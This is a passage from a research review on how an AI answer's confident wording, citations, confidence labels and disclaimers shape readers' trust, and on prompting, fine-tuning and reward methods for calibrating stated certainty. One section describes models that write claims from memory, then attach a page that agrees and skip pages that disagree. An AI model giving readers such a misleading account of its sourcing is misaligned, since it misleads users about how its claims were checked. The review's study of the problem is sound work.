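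In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, while those who could ask it for advice declined 6% and 3%. The later experiments also varied whether money was at stake. When it was, a correct answer earned ten cents, a wrong one cost ten cents, and declining cost nothing. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined: no AI | Declined: with AI | Correct: no AI | Correct: with AI |
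|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (advice on request) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 (advice on request) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (advice shown automatically) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with access to AI gave more answers but got fewer right. The AI's advice must therefore have replaced some answers they would have got right on their own, as well as supplying answers where they had none.

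Only Experiment 2 measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without money at stake, the average was 29.6 for people on their own and 75.9 for people with AI. People on their own answered 28% of the questions correctly, so their confidence was realistic. People with AI answered 10% correctly, about 66 points below their average confidence. Some of the difference in confidence between the groups could come from people who declined to answer and then rated their confidence as very low, but not much. Even if every declined question had a confidence of zero, the average for the questions that people on their own did answer would be only about 36.

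People were more careful when money was at stake. In Experiment 3, it reduced the number of questions on which they asked for advice from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six, and more of their answers were right. They still answered far too often, which shows overreliance in their behavior. A right answer earned ten cents and a wrong one lost ten, so answering paid off on average only for someone more than 50% likely to be right. If the percentages refer to all six questions, people with AI would have lost an average of about 36 cents and people without it about three cents.

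These experiments are strong evidence that wrong advice can inflate people's confidence, but weaker evidence that fluent wording is the cause, because they only compared having AI advice with having none. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the point at which people feel they know enough to reply, but they also list other explanations, such as trust in AI and the lower effort of committing to an answer already on the screen. To separate these explanations, another group would need to see the same wrong answer in tentative wording, such as "It may have been green, but I have no source for that." If that group's confidence stayed near 76, the wording would explain little of the effect.

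### How far the results apply

The experiments use far more false answers than people normally meet. Half of the answers were wrong in the study by Palod and colleagues, and 37% to 50% were wrong in the one by Steyvers and colleagues. Liao and Sundar showed participants only misinformation, and nearly all of the film advice was wrong. This is a sensible way to study how people respond to errors, but it can't show how often people are misled in daily life. It also makes hedging look better than it would in a mostly accurate text. For comparison, Bouchard and colleagues found Wikipedia support for 65% to 79% of the claims in biographies written by models. With the invented estimates in the design above, flat and hedged wording do equally well at a point within that range.

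Participants also read answers instead of holding conversations. Steyvers and Palod and their colleagues showed finished text, while Liao and Sundar allowed one question from a prepared list. A real user can ask "Are you sure?" or request a source. The reply might reveal that a date was invented, or it might defend the date for two more paragraphs. The effect of length suggests that a long defence could persuade the user.

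Some of the models are old, but this matters less for wording than for accuracy, because "I am not sure" means the same thing from GPT-3.5 as from its successors. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried the film questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but often got the others right. People who ask those models will see fewer errors of this kind. They may also come to expect more of AI, and if Colombatto and Fleming are right that such expectations drive perceived confidence, they could find the remaining errors more convincing.

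Readers don't seem to protect themselves by discounting what a chatbot writes, at least on average. People usually give other people's advice too little weight, moving only about a third of the way towards it, but the film experiments show the opposite pattern. Participants in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues also overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. A minority of readers may still be sceptical, and an average would hide them, so researchers running a reader test should ask participants about their attitudes to AI beforehand and report the spread of beliefs.

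Knowledge of the subject seems to protect readers better. Participants in Palod and colleagues' answer-only group judged 80% of answers correctly when they said they knew how to solve the problem, and 47% when they said they did not. The evidence that confident wording and longer explanations raise belief comes mostly from people who lacked such knowledge, so it may not apply to experts, or to general readers on a familiar subject.

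All of these experiments had people consider one answer at a time, so biographies and research reports remain largely untested. None varied the fluency of the prose while holding its length, hedges and content constant. Asking people to judge each sentence may also make them more suspicious than they would be when reading for interest. A closer test would give people a whole biography with a few false dates and causes, some stated flatly and some hedged, then ask without warning how likely several of its claims are to be true. Asking again a week later would show whether readers had remembered the claims but forgotten the hedges.

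## Testing whether readers are misled about sources

The Vestergren biography says her charts played a part in rebuilding the quay at Norrvik and cites the harbour board's report for 1911, which doesn't mention her. The claim is true, but a reader who trusts the citation will wrongly believe that the report supports it.

A test with questions only about the quay would miss this mistake, which can still do harm. A historian might copy the reference into her own book, where later readers would take it as a second confirmation. An editor might open the report, find no mention of Vestergren, and cut a true claim.

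### A separate kind of error

A reader has a *mistaken belief about sourcing* when they wrongly think that a system took a claim from a source or checked it against one. The claim itself may be true or false. A reader can also believe a false claim without being mistaken about its sourcing, for example by accepting the wrong date for Vestergren's depth chart while correctly assuming that the model gave it from memory.

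To detect the error, researchers have to ask participants about the source as well as the claim. The table gives three questions they could ask about the quay.

| What the reader may believe | Question for participants | How to find the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| The report contains the claim | If you read the 1911 report, how likely are you to find this statement in it? | Read the report |
| The system took the claim from the report | Did the system get this statement from the report, from another document, or from its training? | Log the pages it opened before writing |
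| The system checked the claim | Did the system compare this statement with a source before showing it to you? | Log any comparison it made |

An accurate citation can still mislead readers about where a claim came from. A model can write a claim from memory and then search for a page that agrees with it. The page does contain the claim, but a reader who thinks the model got the claim there is mistaken. When it searches for agreement, the model may also pass over pages that disagree.

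A full test would present each claim with no citation, with a citation that supports it, with a citation that does not, or with a supporting citation and the relevant passage. One group of readers would judge whether the claim is true, and another would answer the questions about sourcing, because asking whether a report contains a statement may make people doubt the statement.

In a hypothetical case, readers estimate an 85% chance that the cited document contains the claim when it does, and an 80% chance when it does not. They are badly wrong about the unsupported citations and can barely tell them from the supported ones, but a trust rating would not reveal either problem.

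Researchers rarely ask such questions. Nearly all the experiments on citations and labels measure trust, perceived accuracy, or whether people follow the answer, so readers of these studies mostly have to infer what participants thought about the sources.

### What people think happens before an answer appears

*How do people think AI works?* (2026) describes one of the few polls to ask directly what an AI system does when it responds to a prompt. Of those who replied, 45% said it looks up the exact answer in a database, 28% said it predicts which words should come next, 21% said it follows a prewritten script, and 6% said a person writes each answer. Regular users did no better, with 44% choosing the database and 27% choosing prediction.

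Someone who thinks the answers come from a database will assume that every claim has a source, even if the text cites none. The poll probably overstates this error, though. Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, and a respondent thinking of that could only choose the database option. The question was also about AI in general, so the replies don't show what people would think about a particular date in a biography.

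Interviews better show how people reason about a single answer. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI at least weekly, for an hour each. They showed the participants mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a medicine's side effects, with various confidence indicators and sources.

The interviewees all wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what "confidence" meant. Some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean "you double-checked, you verified", and concluded she wouldn't need to check anything herself. Several people switched between meanings during the interview.

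Links gave a similar impression. One interviewee said that a link makes it seem as if the system "actually went in and did research", even though he had followed links from chatbots to websites that didn't exist.

A sample of eight young people is too small to show how common these interpretations are, but it does show that a confidence label can mislead readers about sources even though the label mentions none.

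### Citations added after the answer

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested how citations affect trust. In March 2024, 303 people each asked a website ten questions of their own choice, and it returned ChatGPT's answers, cut to three sentences. Depending on their group, participants saw zero, one or five citations, shown as bracketed numbers. Some participants got citations that led to relevant pages, while others got citations picked at random from earlier participants' questions. Everyone rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

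The researchers found the relevant pages by entering ChatGPT's finished answer into Google and attaching the top results, so even these pages were not the source of the answer. Participants in any group who thought ChatGPT had consulted the attached pages were therefore wrong. The experiment was a good opportunity to ask participants where they thought the answers came from, but it recorded only their trust.

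Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Trust was clearly higher in both groups with citations than in the group without, but the two did not differ clearly from each other. The gain was modest, at less than a fifth of the standard deviation of the ratings.

Random citations may not have increased trust, although Ding and colleagues conclude that they did. After adjustment for age, politics and other traits, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with no citations, and random citations scored 0.27 points below relevant ones. Random citations therefore raised trust by only about 0.13 points, which could easily be chance because the two estimates behind that figure each have a standard error of about 0.09.

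The standard errors are also too small, because the analysis treats each person's ten ratings as independent. If those ratings have a correlation of 0.2, the true standard errors are about 1.7 times as large. With that correction, the benefit of relevant citations would still be statistically significant, but the difference between relevant and random citations would not.

Records of mouse movements also give reason to doubt that difference. Participants could see a citation's web address only by hovering over its number, and they did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%. In the rest, a random citation looked the same as a relevant one. When participants inspected random citations, their trust averaged 7.55. That drop was too small, and occurred in too few answers, to explain a gap of 0.27. Most participants probably reacted to the presence of a citation without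 learning whether it was relevant.

People who inspected a citation tended to trust the answer less. Ding and colleagues had predicted this from a theory that treats trust as the absence of monitoring. On that theory, people check when they have doubts. But checking could also have caused the doubt, if it revealed an irrelevant web address, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Participants who uncovered a random citation did not trust the chatbot noticeably less on later questions.

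*Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) gives more direct evidence that bad citations can raise trust. In a preregistered experiment with a nationally representative US sample, participants trusted AI search less than traditional search on average. Links and citations significantly increased their trust in AI search, even when they were incorrect or hallucinated.

### Labels for confidence and sources

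A chatbot can also display source icons or a confidence label beneath its answer. Warren and colleagues tested both on 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person spent at least 30 seconds looking at one screenshot of a question and a chatbot's answer. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a pushed block, or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. Some people saw a correct answer and others an incorrect one. The incorrect labetalol answer gave a starting dose of 500 milligrams instead of 100.

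One group saw only the answer. The others also saw one of five indicators: a high or low confidence label, the same label in a chat bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), a row of source icons, or the icons with a note on how much the sources agreed. The researchers assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was correct. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the answer's accuracy, their trust in the chatbot, and whether it gave them enough information to judge the answer. They then learned whether the answer was correct and rated their trust again.

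The table gives the main differences as *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The value for high versus low confidence was calculated from the published averages.

| Rating | Higher group | Lower group | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct answer | Incorrect answer | 0.16 |
| Accuracy | High confidence | Low confidence | 0.17 |
| Trust | Source icons | Percentage | 0.16 |
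| Trust | Confidence label | Percentage | 0.13 |
| Enough information | Icons with wording | Chat bubble | 0.14 |
| Trust, after the reveal | Correct answer | Incorrect answer | 1.94 |

These effects are small before the reveal and much larger after it. A random person from the higher group would give a higher rating than a random person from the lower group about 55% of the time with a d of 0.16, and about 91% of the time with a d of 1.94. None of the indicators significantly raised trust or perceived accuracy compared with an answer that had no indicator.

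An arbitrary confidence label had only a small effect on how accurate readers thought an answer was, but it still matters because whether the answer was right or wrong had about the same effect. Most readers evidently couldn't judge the answers for themselves, so they used the label as a guide.

Once participants knew whether the answer was correct, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust. Warren and colleagues take this as evidence that accuracy ultimately matters most. That may be so, but indicators are meant to help people who don't know the right answer, and these participants no longer needed that help. People who read a biography are rarely told which of its claims are right, so the ratings participants gave before they were told are the better guide to ordinary reading.

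After the reveal, trust fell by an average of 0.57 points when the chatbot had displayed high confidence, compared with 0.41 when it had displayed low confidence. Warren and colleagues suggest that people judge confident errors especially harshly, and therefore recommend cautious indicators. The fall may have been larger partly because high confidence had earned more favourable ratings to begin with.

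People were warier of the medical answers in general, rating them as less accurate than the others whichever confidence indicator they saw. The gap between their ratings of correct and incorrect answers did not vary reliably by topic, so they were apparently no better at spotting a fivefold error in a drug dose than bad advice about a plant. Warren and colleagues also describe confidence indicators as less effective on medical questions, but they found no significant interaction between topic and confidence in their analysis of perceived accuracy.

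Some of the source icons appeared with text that made claims about sourcing. One version of the medical answer referred to "the sources I checked", although the researchers had written the text and no chatbot had checked anything. A participant who believed this claim was misled about the answer's sources. The researchers did not ask participants whether the chatbot had consulted any sources, so the experiment can't show how many believed it had.

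### A warning about the data behind the answer

A notice might correct readers who overestimate the sources behind an answer. An experiment in Germany, published in 2026, tested this on 508 people, who read a chatbot's explanation of nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half also saw a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that its answers might be of poor quality.

The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found the information. It slightly lowered ratings of the chatbot's objectivity, but the drop was smaller than the minimum the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

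Many participants may not have taken in the notice, since 55% failed a check asking whether they had received information about the chatbot's data sources. The notice still had no effect when those people were excluded, so inattention can't be the whole explanation. The notice was general, like the small print that companies put beneath a chat window, and gave no reason to doubt any particular sentence. The chatbot's information was also correct, so a disclaimer that lowered its credibility would have made readers' judgments less accurate.

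The researchers also asked participants what they assumed the chatbot's answers were based on, which is close to asking about sources. Their published hypotheses and results concern the ratings, not the responses to this question. Comparing those responses between the two groups would show whether the disclaimer corrected people's beliefs about the data even though their trust stayed the same.

A second experiment by the same team suggests that a named source can have a larger effect than a label or a notice. The 1,059 participants read the same text and rated its credibility at an average of 5.38 out of 7 when it was attributed to a human scientist and 4.96 when it was attributed to the chatbot.

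### How often people check

Citations would mislead fewer people if readers routinely opened them. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users in May 2025. Almost 95% said they checked answers some of the time, 14 people said they always did, and 39 said they never did. The most common method was to look for more information online, followed by reviewing the sources the chatbot provided. One of the least common was asking the chatbot how confident it was.

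The survey also suggests that people check selectively. About 39% of respondents reported that an important subject prompted them to double-check. Opinion was evenly balanced on whether to assume an answer is accurate until proven otherwise, with average agreement of 3.1 on a five-point scale.

These are self-reported habits, and observed behaviour is less reassuring. Hovering over a citation takes almost no effort, yet participants in the experiment by Ding and colleagues did it for only a tenth of answers. More people hovered at least once when there were five citations (58%) than when there was one (25%), although having five also makes an accidental hover more likely. Hovering showed only the web address, so even these people had not read the source.

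Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) provide the most detailed record in *The Decision to Verify*. They gave 199 people six difficult factual questions, each with an answer from a chatbot that was right half the time. Participants could follow working links in the answers, open a Google search with a button beside the chatbot, or use any other website or chatbot. A browser extension recorded which pages they visited, and participants received a small payment for correct answers.

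Participants visited an average of 1.7 ordinary web pages per question, not counting chatbots and AI summaries. Only 1% of these visits, or roughly 20 across almost 1,200 answers, were to pages the chatbot had linked to. Participants used a search engine to check answers instead. This is a reasonable way to find out whether a claim is true, but it doesn't show whether the cited page supports the claim, so readers can still be wrong about the sourcing after they check.

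Whether people checked depended much more on the person than on the question. Eighty-two participants visited ordinary web pages for all six questions, and 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to visit them. Participants were no more likely to consult other pages when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right.

Participants still relied too much on the chatbot when they had access to the web. After adjustment for differences between people and questions, the odds of a correct final answer were about eight times higher when the chatbot had been right than when it had been wrong. Visiting more ordinary web pages did not predict better answers.

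This is partly because Yazan and colleagues picked questions on which sources conflict or are easy to misread. For example, they asked which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity, after Brazil. The right answer was Colombia, but some pages, including a Wikipedia entry, ranked Venezuela higher. Someone who checked the chatbot's wrong answer could easily find a page that agreed with it. Checking would probably work better when reliable sources agree.

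Yazan and colleagues recommend consulting other AI systems to verify answers, but their data support this advice only weakly. Participants who generally consulted more of these systems were more accurate overall, yet the same person was no more accurate on the questions for which they consulted more of them. The difference in accuracy may therefore be due to the kind of person who seeks a second opinion.

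Neither experiment shows how often people open links in everyday use. Participants who installed a tracking extension knew they were being watched, which may have made them more diligent. The search button may also have drawn them away from the chatbot's links. Logs from a commercial chatbot, with separate counts for medical, historical and casual questions, would give a better estimate.

### When sources help

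There is good evidence that sources can make people more discerning. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues first had people think aloud as they read a model's answers, then ran an experiment on the features that seemed to matter. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Clickable sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. Inconsistencies within an explanation could also reduce overreliance, since readers could see that something was wrong without opening another page.

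The results can look contradictory, but the experiments gave people different things to do with the sources and measured different responses.

| Study | What participants could do | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Click on sources | Reliance on right and wrong answers | More reliance on right answers, less on wrong ones |
| Ding and colleagues | Hover to see a web address | Trust | About 0.4 points higher out of ten with citations |
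| Warren and colleagues | Look at icons in a screenshot | Trust and perceived accuracy | No significant gain over an answer without icons |
| Yazan and colleagues | Open links or search the web | Final answers | Overreliance persisted, and almost nobody opened the links |

Whether readers open the source is probably the most important difference. An unopened citation can only suggest that evidence exists, and it does this equally well for true and false claims. A reader who opens the page may find that it contradicts the claim or never mentions it. According to Warren and colleagues' summary of work by Kim and colleagues, people who verified the sources were better at telling when to rely on an answer, though some overreliance remained. Careful people may be more likely to open sources, so the comparison can't show how much reluctant readers would gain if they were made to open them. The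 same limitation applies to the finding that a button lowered trust in a chatbot's false health claims.

Readers can use a link to catch a wrong answer only if the linked page shows the error. The random pages in Ding and colleagues' experiment could at most show that a citation was irrelevant, and some pages that Yazan and colleagues' participants found supported the wrong answer. Many citations in AI-written reports don't support their claims, so a test that uses only supporting citations will make sources look more helpful than they are in practice.

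Showing the relevant passage beside the claim might help people who won't open the source. The interviewees wanted to see which part of an answer came from a source, and preferred excerpts because they took less work to check. Warren and colleagues also cite earlier research in which drop-down evidence led people to engage more with sources when judging whether a claim was true. An excerpt would have exposed the problem with the Norrvik quay claim at once, because the harbour board's report has no sentence about Vestergren to quote. But a system can quote a passage out of context or invent one, and readers may be less likely to open a document if they think they have already seen the important part.

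Higher stakes may make people check sources more, but the evidence is mixed. Survey respondents said that important subjects prompted them to verify answers, and participants in the screenshot experiment rated medical answers lower. However, they did so whether the answers were correct or incorrect, and they had no decision to make or link to open. Readers who become warier but don't check the source are no better informed about it.

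An experiment could separate these explanations by showing all participants the same claims. It would vary whether the source appears as a bare link or with an excerpt, whether the source supports the claim, and how much participants earn for a correct judgement. Half the participants would have to open the source before answering, so that the comparison did not depend on who chose to click. Each participant would then estimate how likely the claim is to be true and how likely the source is to contain it. If excerpts improved only the second estimate, they would have corrected beliefs about what the source says without helping participants judge whether the claim is true.

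## Making stated certainty fit the evidence, and checking that it does

Few readers open the sources behind a confident claim, so it helps to correct the wording before they see it. An operator who has only a chat window can change the model's instructions. Anyone who can retrain the model can teach it to hedge, or reward it for stating the right level of confidence. The methods below fit the model's wording to its own confidence, or to its record on questions with known answers. None of them has the model look anything up, so they fit the wording to the evidence for a particular claim only indirectly.

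### Changing the instructions

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on ten sets of questions to see how far a prompt can make a model's wording match its confidence. It used cMFG, the faithfulness score that weights every level of confidence equally. Without an instruction to hedge, the models mostly scored about 0.5 or lower. A plain request to express uncertainty raised the score by up to 0.2, and the phrasing of the request made little consistent difference. More elaborate prompts, including worked examples, personas and the promise of a reward, added at most about 0.08 to a model's average.

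Their own method is inspired by metacognition, or awareness of one's own thinking. Given a master prompt, a strong model such as GPT-4o writes a set of instructions, which the operator places before every user's question. The most effective instructions described the answering model as highly sensitive to how much it knows and gave it examples of hedged language. Averaged over the ten question sets, they raised cMFG by up to 0.30 compared with no instruction and by up to 0.24 compared with the plain request, while accuracy stayed roughly the same.

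Liu and colleagues also tried instructions that kept the examples of hedged language but left out the description of metacognition. The table gives cMFG on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, when GPT-4o wrote the instructions.

| Model | Plain request to hedge | Hedging examples only | Examples and metacognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
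| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

The researchers call the metacognitive part crucial, but the examples alone account for 46% to 84% of the gain in the table. An operator could get much of the benefit by adding a list of phrases such as "I think" and "possibly" to the prompt.

These scores also can't show whether the models hedged the right claims, because a model that hedges every claim equally can score about 0.75, the best result here. The models may have hedged more selectively, but we would need a plot of decisiveness against confidence to tell.

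People comparing answers preferred those written under the new instructions to those from the plain request 83% of the time. That is encouraging for a company worried that users will dislike hedges. It is weaker evidence that the hedges helped, because people can prefer an answer without forming more accurate beliefs from it.

Liu and colleagues also warn that methods for matching confidence to accuracy can make wording less faithful. GPT-4o-mini's cMFG on PopQA fell from 0.57 to 0.21 with Fact-and-Reflection, which prompts a model to set out facts and reflect on them before it gives a confidence. It fell to 0.13 with a method that reweights token probabilities. The two goals differ, so some conflict is plausible, but the size of the drop is doubtful. cMFG can't fall below 0.2 when each answer contains one claim and every band of confidence contains answers, because no wording can express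 a confidence very far from a middling one. A score of 0.13 therefore suggests that some bands were empty.

### Training the model on hedged answers

The rest of the prompt can weaken a standing instruction, but fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) can make hedging a model's default. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) took answers from three open-weight models and added hedges that reflected how far the answers agreed with one another. They then fine-tuned each model on its own hedged answers.

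The researchers drew ten answers to each of 5,654 questions. For every answer, a second model judged how many of the other nine did not contradict it, and a fixed table turned that share into a phrase. The phrases run from "impossible" for a share of 0.1 or less, through "possible" at around 0.5, to "certain" above 0.9. In one version, another model worked the phrase into the sentence. In a version that needed less computation, the researchers added a sentence such as "It is likely" at the end. They trained the model on all ten answers, including the rare ones, so that it would learn new wording without changing how often it gave each answer.

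Suppose seven of ten answers date a chart to 1907, two to 1904 and one to 1910. Each 1907 answer matches six of the other nine, a share of 0.67, so it becomes "It is likely that the chart came out in 1907." Each 1904 answer matches one of the other nine and gets the phrase "almost impossible", and the 1910 answer matches none and gets "impossible".

Replies at the low end of this scale are odd. "It is impossible that the chart came out in 1910" sounds like a denial, yet the model gives it as its answer. When the researchers asked who directed *Two of Us*, a trained model replied that Bryan Elsley was unlikely to have directed it. A reader would wonder why the model mentioned him, and "I don't know" would be clearer.

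The table gives cMFG on PopQA.

| Model | No instruction | Asked to hedge | Trained, hedge in the sentence | Trained, hedge at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

The two OLMo models scored slightly above the 0.75 or so that uniform hedging can achieve, which suggests that their hedges varied with their confidence. The larger one scored nearly as well, 0.76 and 0.77, on two sets of questions it had not trained on. Its accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points. Preparing the training data took 15 hours and fine-tuning took about two and a half on a single high-end graphics processor, so the method needs little compute for anyone who has the model's weights.

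Eikema and colleagues worked with short answers, at least 98% of which contained a single claim. A biography contains many claims, some of which need hedges of different strengths and many of which need none. A model trained on one-sentence answers may not be able to adjust its hedging from claim to claim.

In a preregistered 2026 experiment, researchers also tried, without success, to train Gemma 3 4B to express the agreement between its samples as a verbal confidence. Gemma 3 4B is smaller than the models in the table, but we can't tell whether size explains the difference without a test of both recipes on the same models. Training on agreement between samples is promising, but developers should still expect to have to show that it worked.

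### Rewarding text for the forecasts that readers make

A fixed table of phrases works as intended only if readers interpret "likely" as the table defines it. Band and colleagues avoided this requirement by training Llama 2 7B, in two stages, on the forecasts a reader would make from a whole paragraph.

The first stage taught the model, Llama 2, to express confidence. The model wrote many paragraphs on the same topic, and a stronger model merged them into one, giving each claim a confidence based on how many of the originals contained it. If 90% of the paragraphs named one band as the answer and 5% named another, the merged paragraph would name both and give them chances of 90% and 5%. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 2 on the merged paragraphs.

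In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model wrote paragraphs on topics from a trivia quiz. A simulated reader, built from two language models, took each paragraph, listed the possible answers to the quiz question and gave each one a probability. The reward depended on the right answer:

> reward = log(probability that the reader gives to the right answer)

To see why this favours honest wording, suppose the model's knowledge supports a 60% chance that a chart came out in 1907 and a 40% chance that it came out in 1904. The table shows the average reward for three ways of writing about the date, using natural logarithms and made-up forecasts.

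| Wording | Reader's forecast for 1907 and 1904 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| "It came out in 1907." | 95% and 5% | −1.23 |
| "It came out in 1907 or 1904." | 50% and 50% | −0.69 |
| "There is a 60% chance that it was 1907, and otherwise it was 1904." | 60% and 40% | −0.67 |

The flat sentence does worst because the logarithm heavily penalizes a confident error. The forecast that matches the real chances has the highest average reward. A second term in the reward kept the model close to its first-stage version, to discourage exploiting quirks of the simulated reader.

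The researchers compared the result with a version of Llama 2 7B that they had also trained by reinforcement learning, but only for factual accuracy. Human readers made forecasts from both models' paragraphs and were told to ignore what they already knew. For biographies, which neither model had trained on, Claude 2 split the text into claims, checked them against Wikipedia and identified the confidence expressed in each.

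| Measure | Trained for accuracy | After stage one | After stage two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, human readers: calibration error | 0.404 | 0.163 | 0.116 |
| Trivia, human readers: accuracy | 59.6% | 57.4% | 60.1% |
| Biographies: calibration error | 0.601 | 0.301 | 0.266 |
| Biographies: claims right | 39.9% | 44.5% | 46.8% |

This is stronger evidence than a faithfulness score because the researchers compared what people believed after reading the paragraphs with the right answers. The first stage produced more than four-fifths of the improvement in calibration on both tests. A team that can't afford reinforcement learning could stop there and lose relatively little.

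The biographies improved, but more than half of their claims were wrong, and their calibration error was large, at 0.266. GPT-4, a stronger model, did better without the elaborate training. When simply prompted to state its uncertainty as probabilities, it got 76% of its claims right and had a calibration error of 0.210.

Band and colleagues attribute the biographies' higher accuracy to a larger share of less precise claims. In a sample biography of Rory Byrne, who designed Formula One cars, the trained model gives confidence levels of 50% and 75% for the details of his career. It uses "certain" only for the statement that he had a profound impact on the sport's cars, which is well calibrated but tells the reader almost nothing.

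Calibration also got worse as the questions moved away from the training data. With simulated readers, the error was 0.108 on trivia, 0.213 on science exam questions and 0.342 on biomedical questions. The model trained for accuracy did much worse on all three, with an error of 0.620 on the biomedical questions. Many of the confidence statements were percentages, which are easy for a reader to use, so the results don't show how well the method would work with words like "probably" and "perhaps".

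Later work has pursued the same aim with different methods. Liu and Wang trained a newer Llama model to attach a confidence score to every claim. The training made its biographies more accurate, but the scores were less informative than giving every claim the same score would have been. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, object to all explicit hedges because readers can't tell exactly what "likely" means, or whether "80%" describes the model's confidence or the real chance of being right. Instead of adding a hedge, they make the claim itself vaguer.

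### Making a claim less specific

Someone who isn't sure of a person's exact date of birth may give only the year. That answer has no hedge and is more likely to be true than a full date. Jiang and colleagues turned this habit into a procedure that aims for a set level of reliability. It doesn't need access to the model's weights, but it needs a set of similar questions with known answers.

Suppose that a model states that someone was born on 4 August 1961 and that the editor wants claims of this kind to be right at least 80% of the time. The procedure has four steps:

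1. Ask the model the same question 100 times and group the answers that mean the same thing.
2. Start with the most common answer and add the others in order of closeness. Closeness matters more than frequency here, so 5 August 1961 would join before 1958 even if the model gave 1958 more often.
3. At several sizes of group, have a strong model write a claim that fits every answer in the group and none outside it.
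4. Do the same for the questions with known answers, and find how many of the 100 answers a claim has to cover before enough claims are right.

With invented figures, the results might look like this:

| Claim | Answers covered | Claims right at that coverage, on known questions |
|---|---|---|
| Born on 4 August 1961 | 34 of 100 | 41% |
| Born in August 1961 | 52 of 100 | 55% |
| Born in 1961 | 71 of 100 | 68% |
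| Born in the early 1960s | 92 of 100 | 84% |

The editor would print "born in the early 1960s". With a target of 65%, "born in 1961" would be acceptable. The last column distinguishes this method from simply trusting agreement between samples. In the example, claims that cover 92% of the model's answers are right only 84% of the time, and the threshold accounts for this gap.

Conformal methods are statistical methods that use past cases to guarantee an error rate. The one used here accepts a threshold only if the results on the known questions would be very unlikely if the error rate were above the limit. For example, an editor could ask for a 90% chance that no more than a fifth of new claims will be wrong.

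The guarantee holds on average across many questions of the same kind, so it doesn't apply to any single date, and a threshold set on trivia questions may fail on questions about obscure surveyors. It also doesn't remove errors that the model repeats. If the model gives the same wrong date in 95 of 100 answers, that date already covers enough of the answers to be published unchanged.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method with Llama 3 8B on SimpleQA, using half of the questions to set thresholds and half to check them. Accuracy on the second half stayed within the guaranteed range and close to its lower limit, so the method did not make claims much vaguer than the target required. They also note that the small model became more accurate than GPT-4o, which scored 38.2% on the same benchmark. This comparison favors the method because the grader accepted vague answers. For example, when asked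 where Pepi Litman was born, the system changed its answer from "Kiev" to "a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine".

Sampling 100 answers and calling a stronger model several times for every claim would take a lot of computation in a long report. Jiang and colleagues therefore used the rewritten answers to fine-tune a small model that rewrites a claim to a requested level of confidence in one step. On claims from biographies, the share supported by Wikipedia rose with the requested level. A model without this training did not follow the levels consistently.

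The examples show that making claims better supported can make them less informative. The rewriter correctly left the founding of the United States on 4 July 1776 alone at every level shown. It changed a claim that Miguel Díaz was born on 8 May 1994 to "in the year 1994", which is still useful. At a higher level, it wrote that he was born on a day that is not a typical or common birthdate, which gives almost no information and doesn't follow from the original claim.

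### Rewarding calibrated confidence in reasoning models

Developers often train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which encourages guessing in the same way as a benchmark that scores only accuracy. RLCR, the method from *Beyond Binary Rewards*, has the model state a confidence c with its answer and subtracts a penalty for a poor one:

> reward = z − (c − z)²

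Here z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer with a stated confidence c of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.99. A wrong answer gets −0.81 with the same confidence, but only −0.04 with a confidence of 0.2. If the model's chance of being right is p, its average reward is highest, at p², when c equals p. The model therefore gets more reward on average by stating its confidence accurately and by being right more often.

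Wang and colleagues, whose September 2026 paper found that this training lowered calibration error without improving discrimination, also explain why. Reasoning models start out stating a few high values almost every time, and reinforcement learning can only reward what a model tries. The push that training gives to each confidence value is:

> push = how often the model states the value × (the value's average reward − the overall average reward)

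Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being right on a hard question, but states a confidence of 0.95 in 999 of 1,000 attempts and 0.2 in the other. Stating 0.2 would earn about 0.56 more reward on average, but training's push towards it is only about 0.0006. If the model already stated 0.2 half the time, the push would be about 0.14, or 250 times as strong, and there is no push towards a value that never comes up in training.

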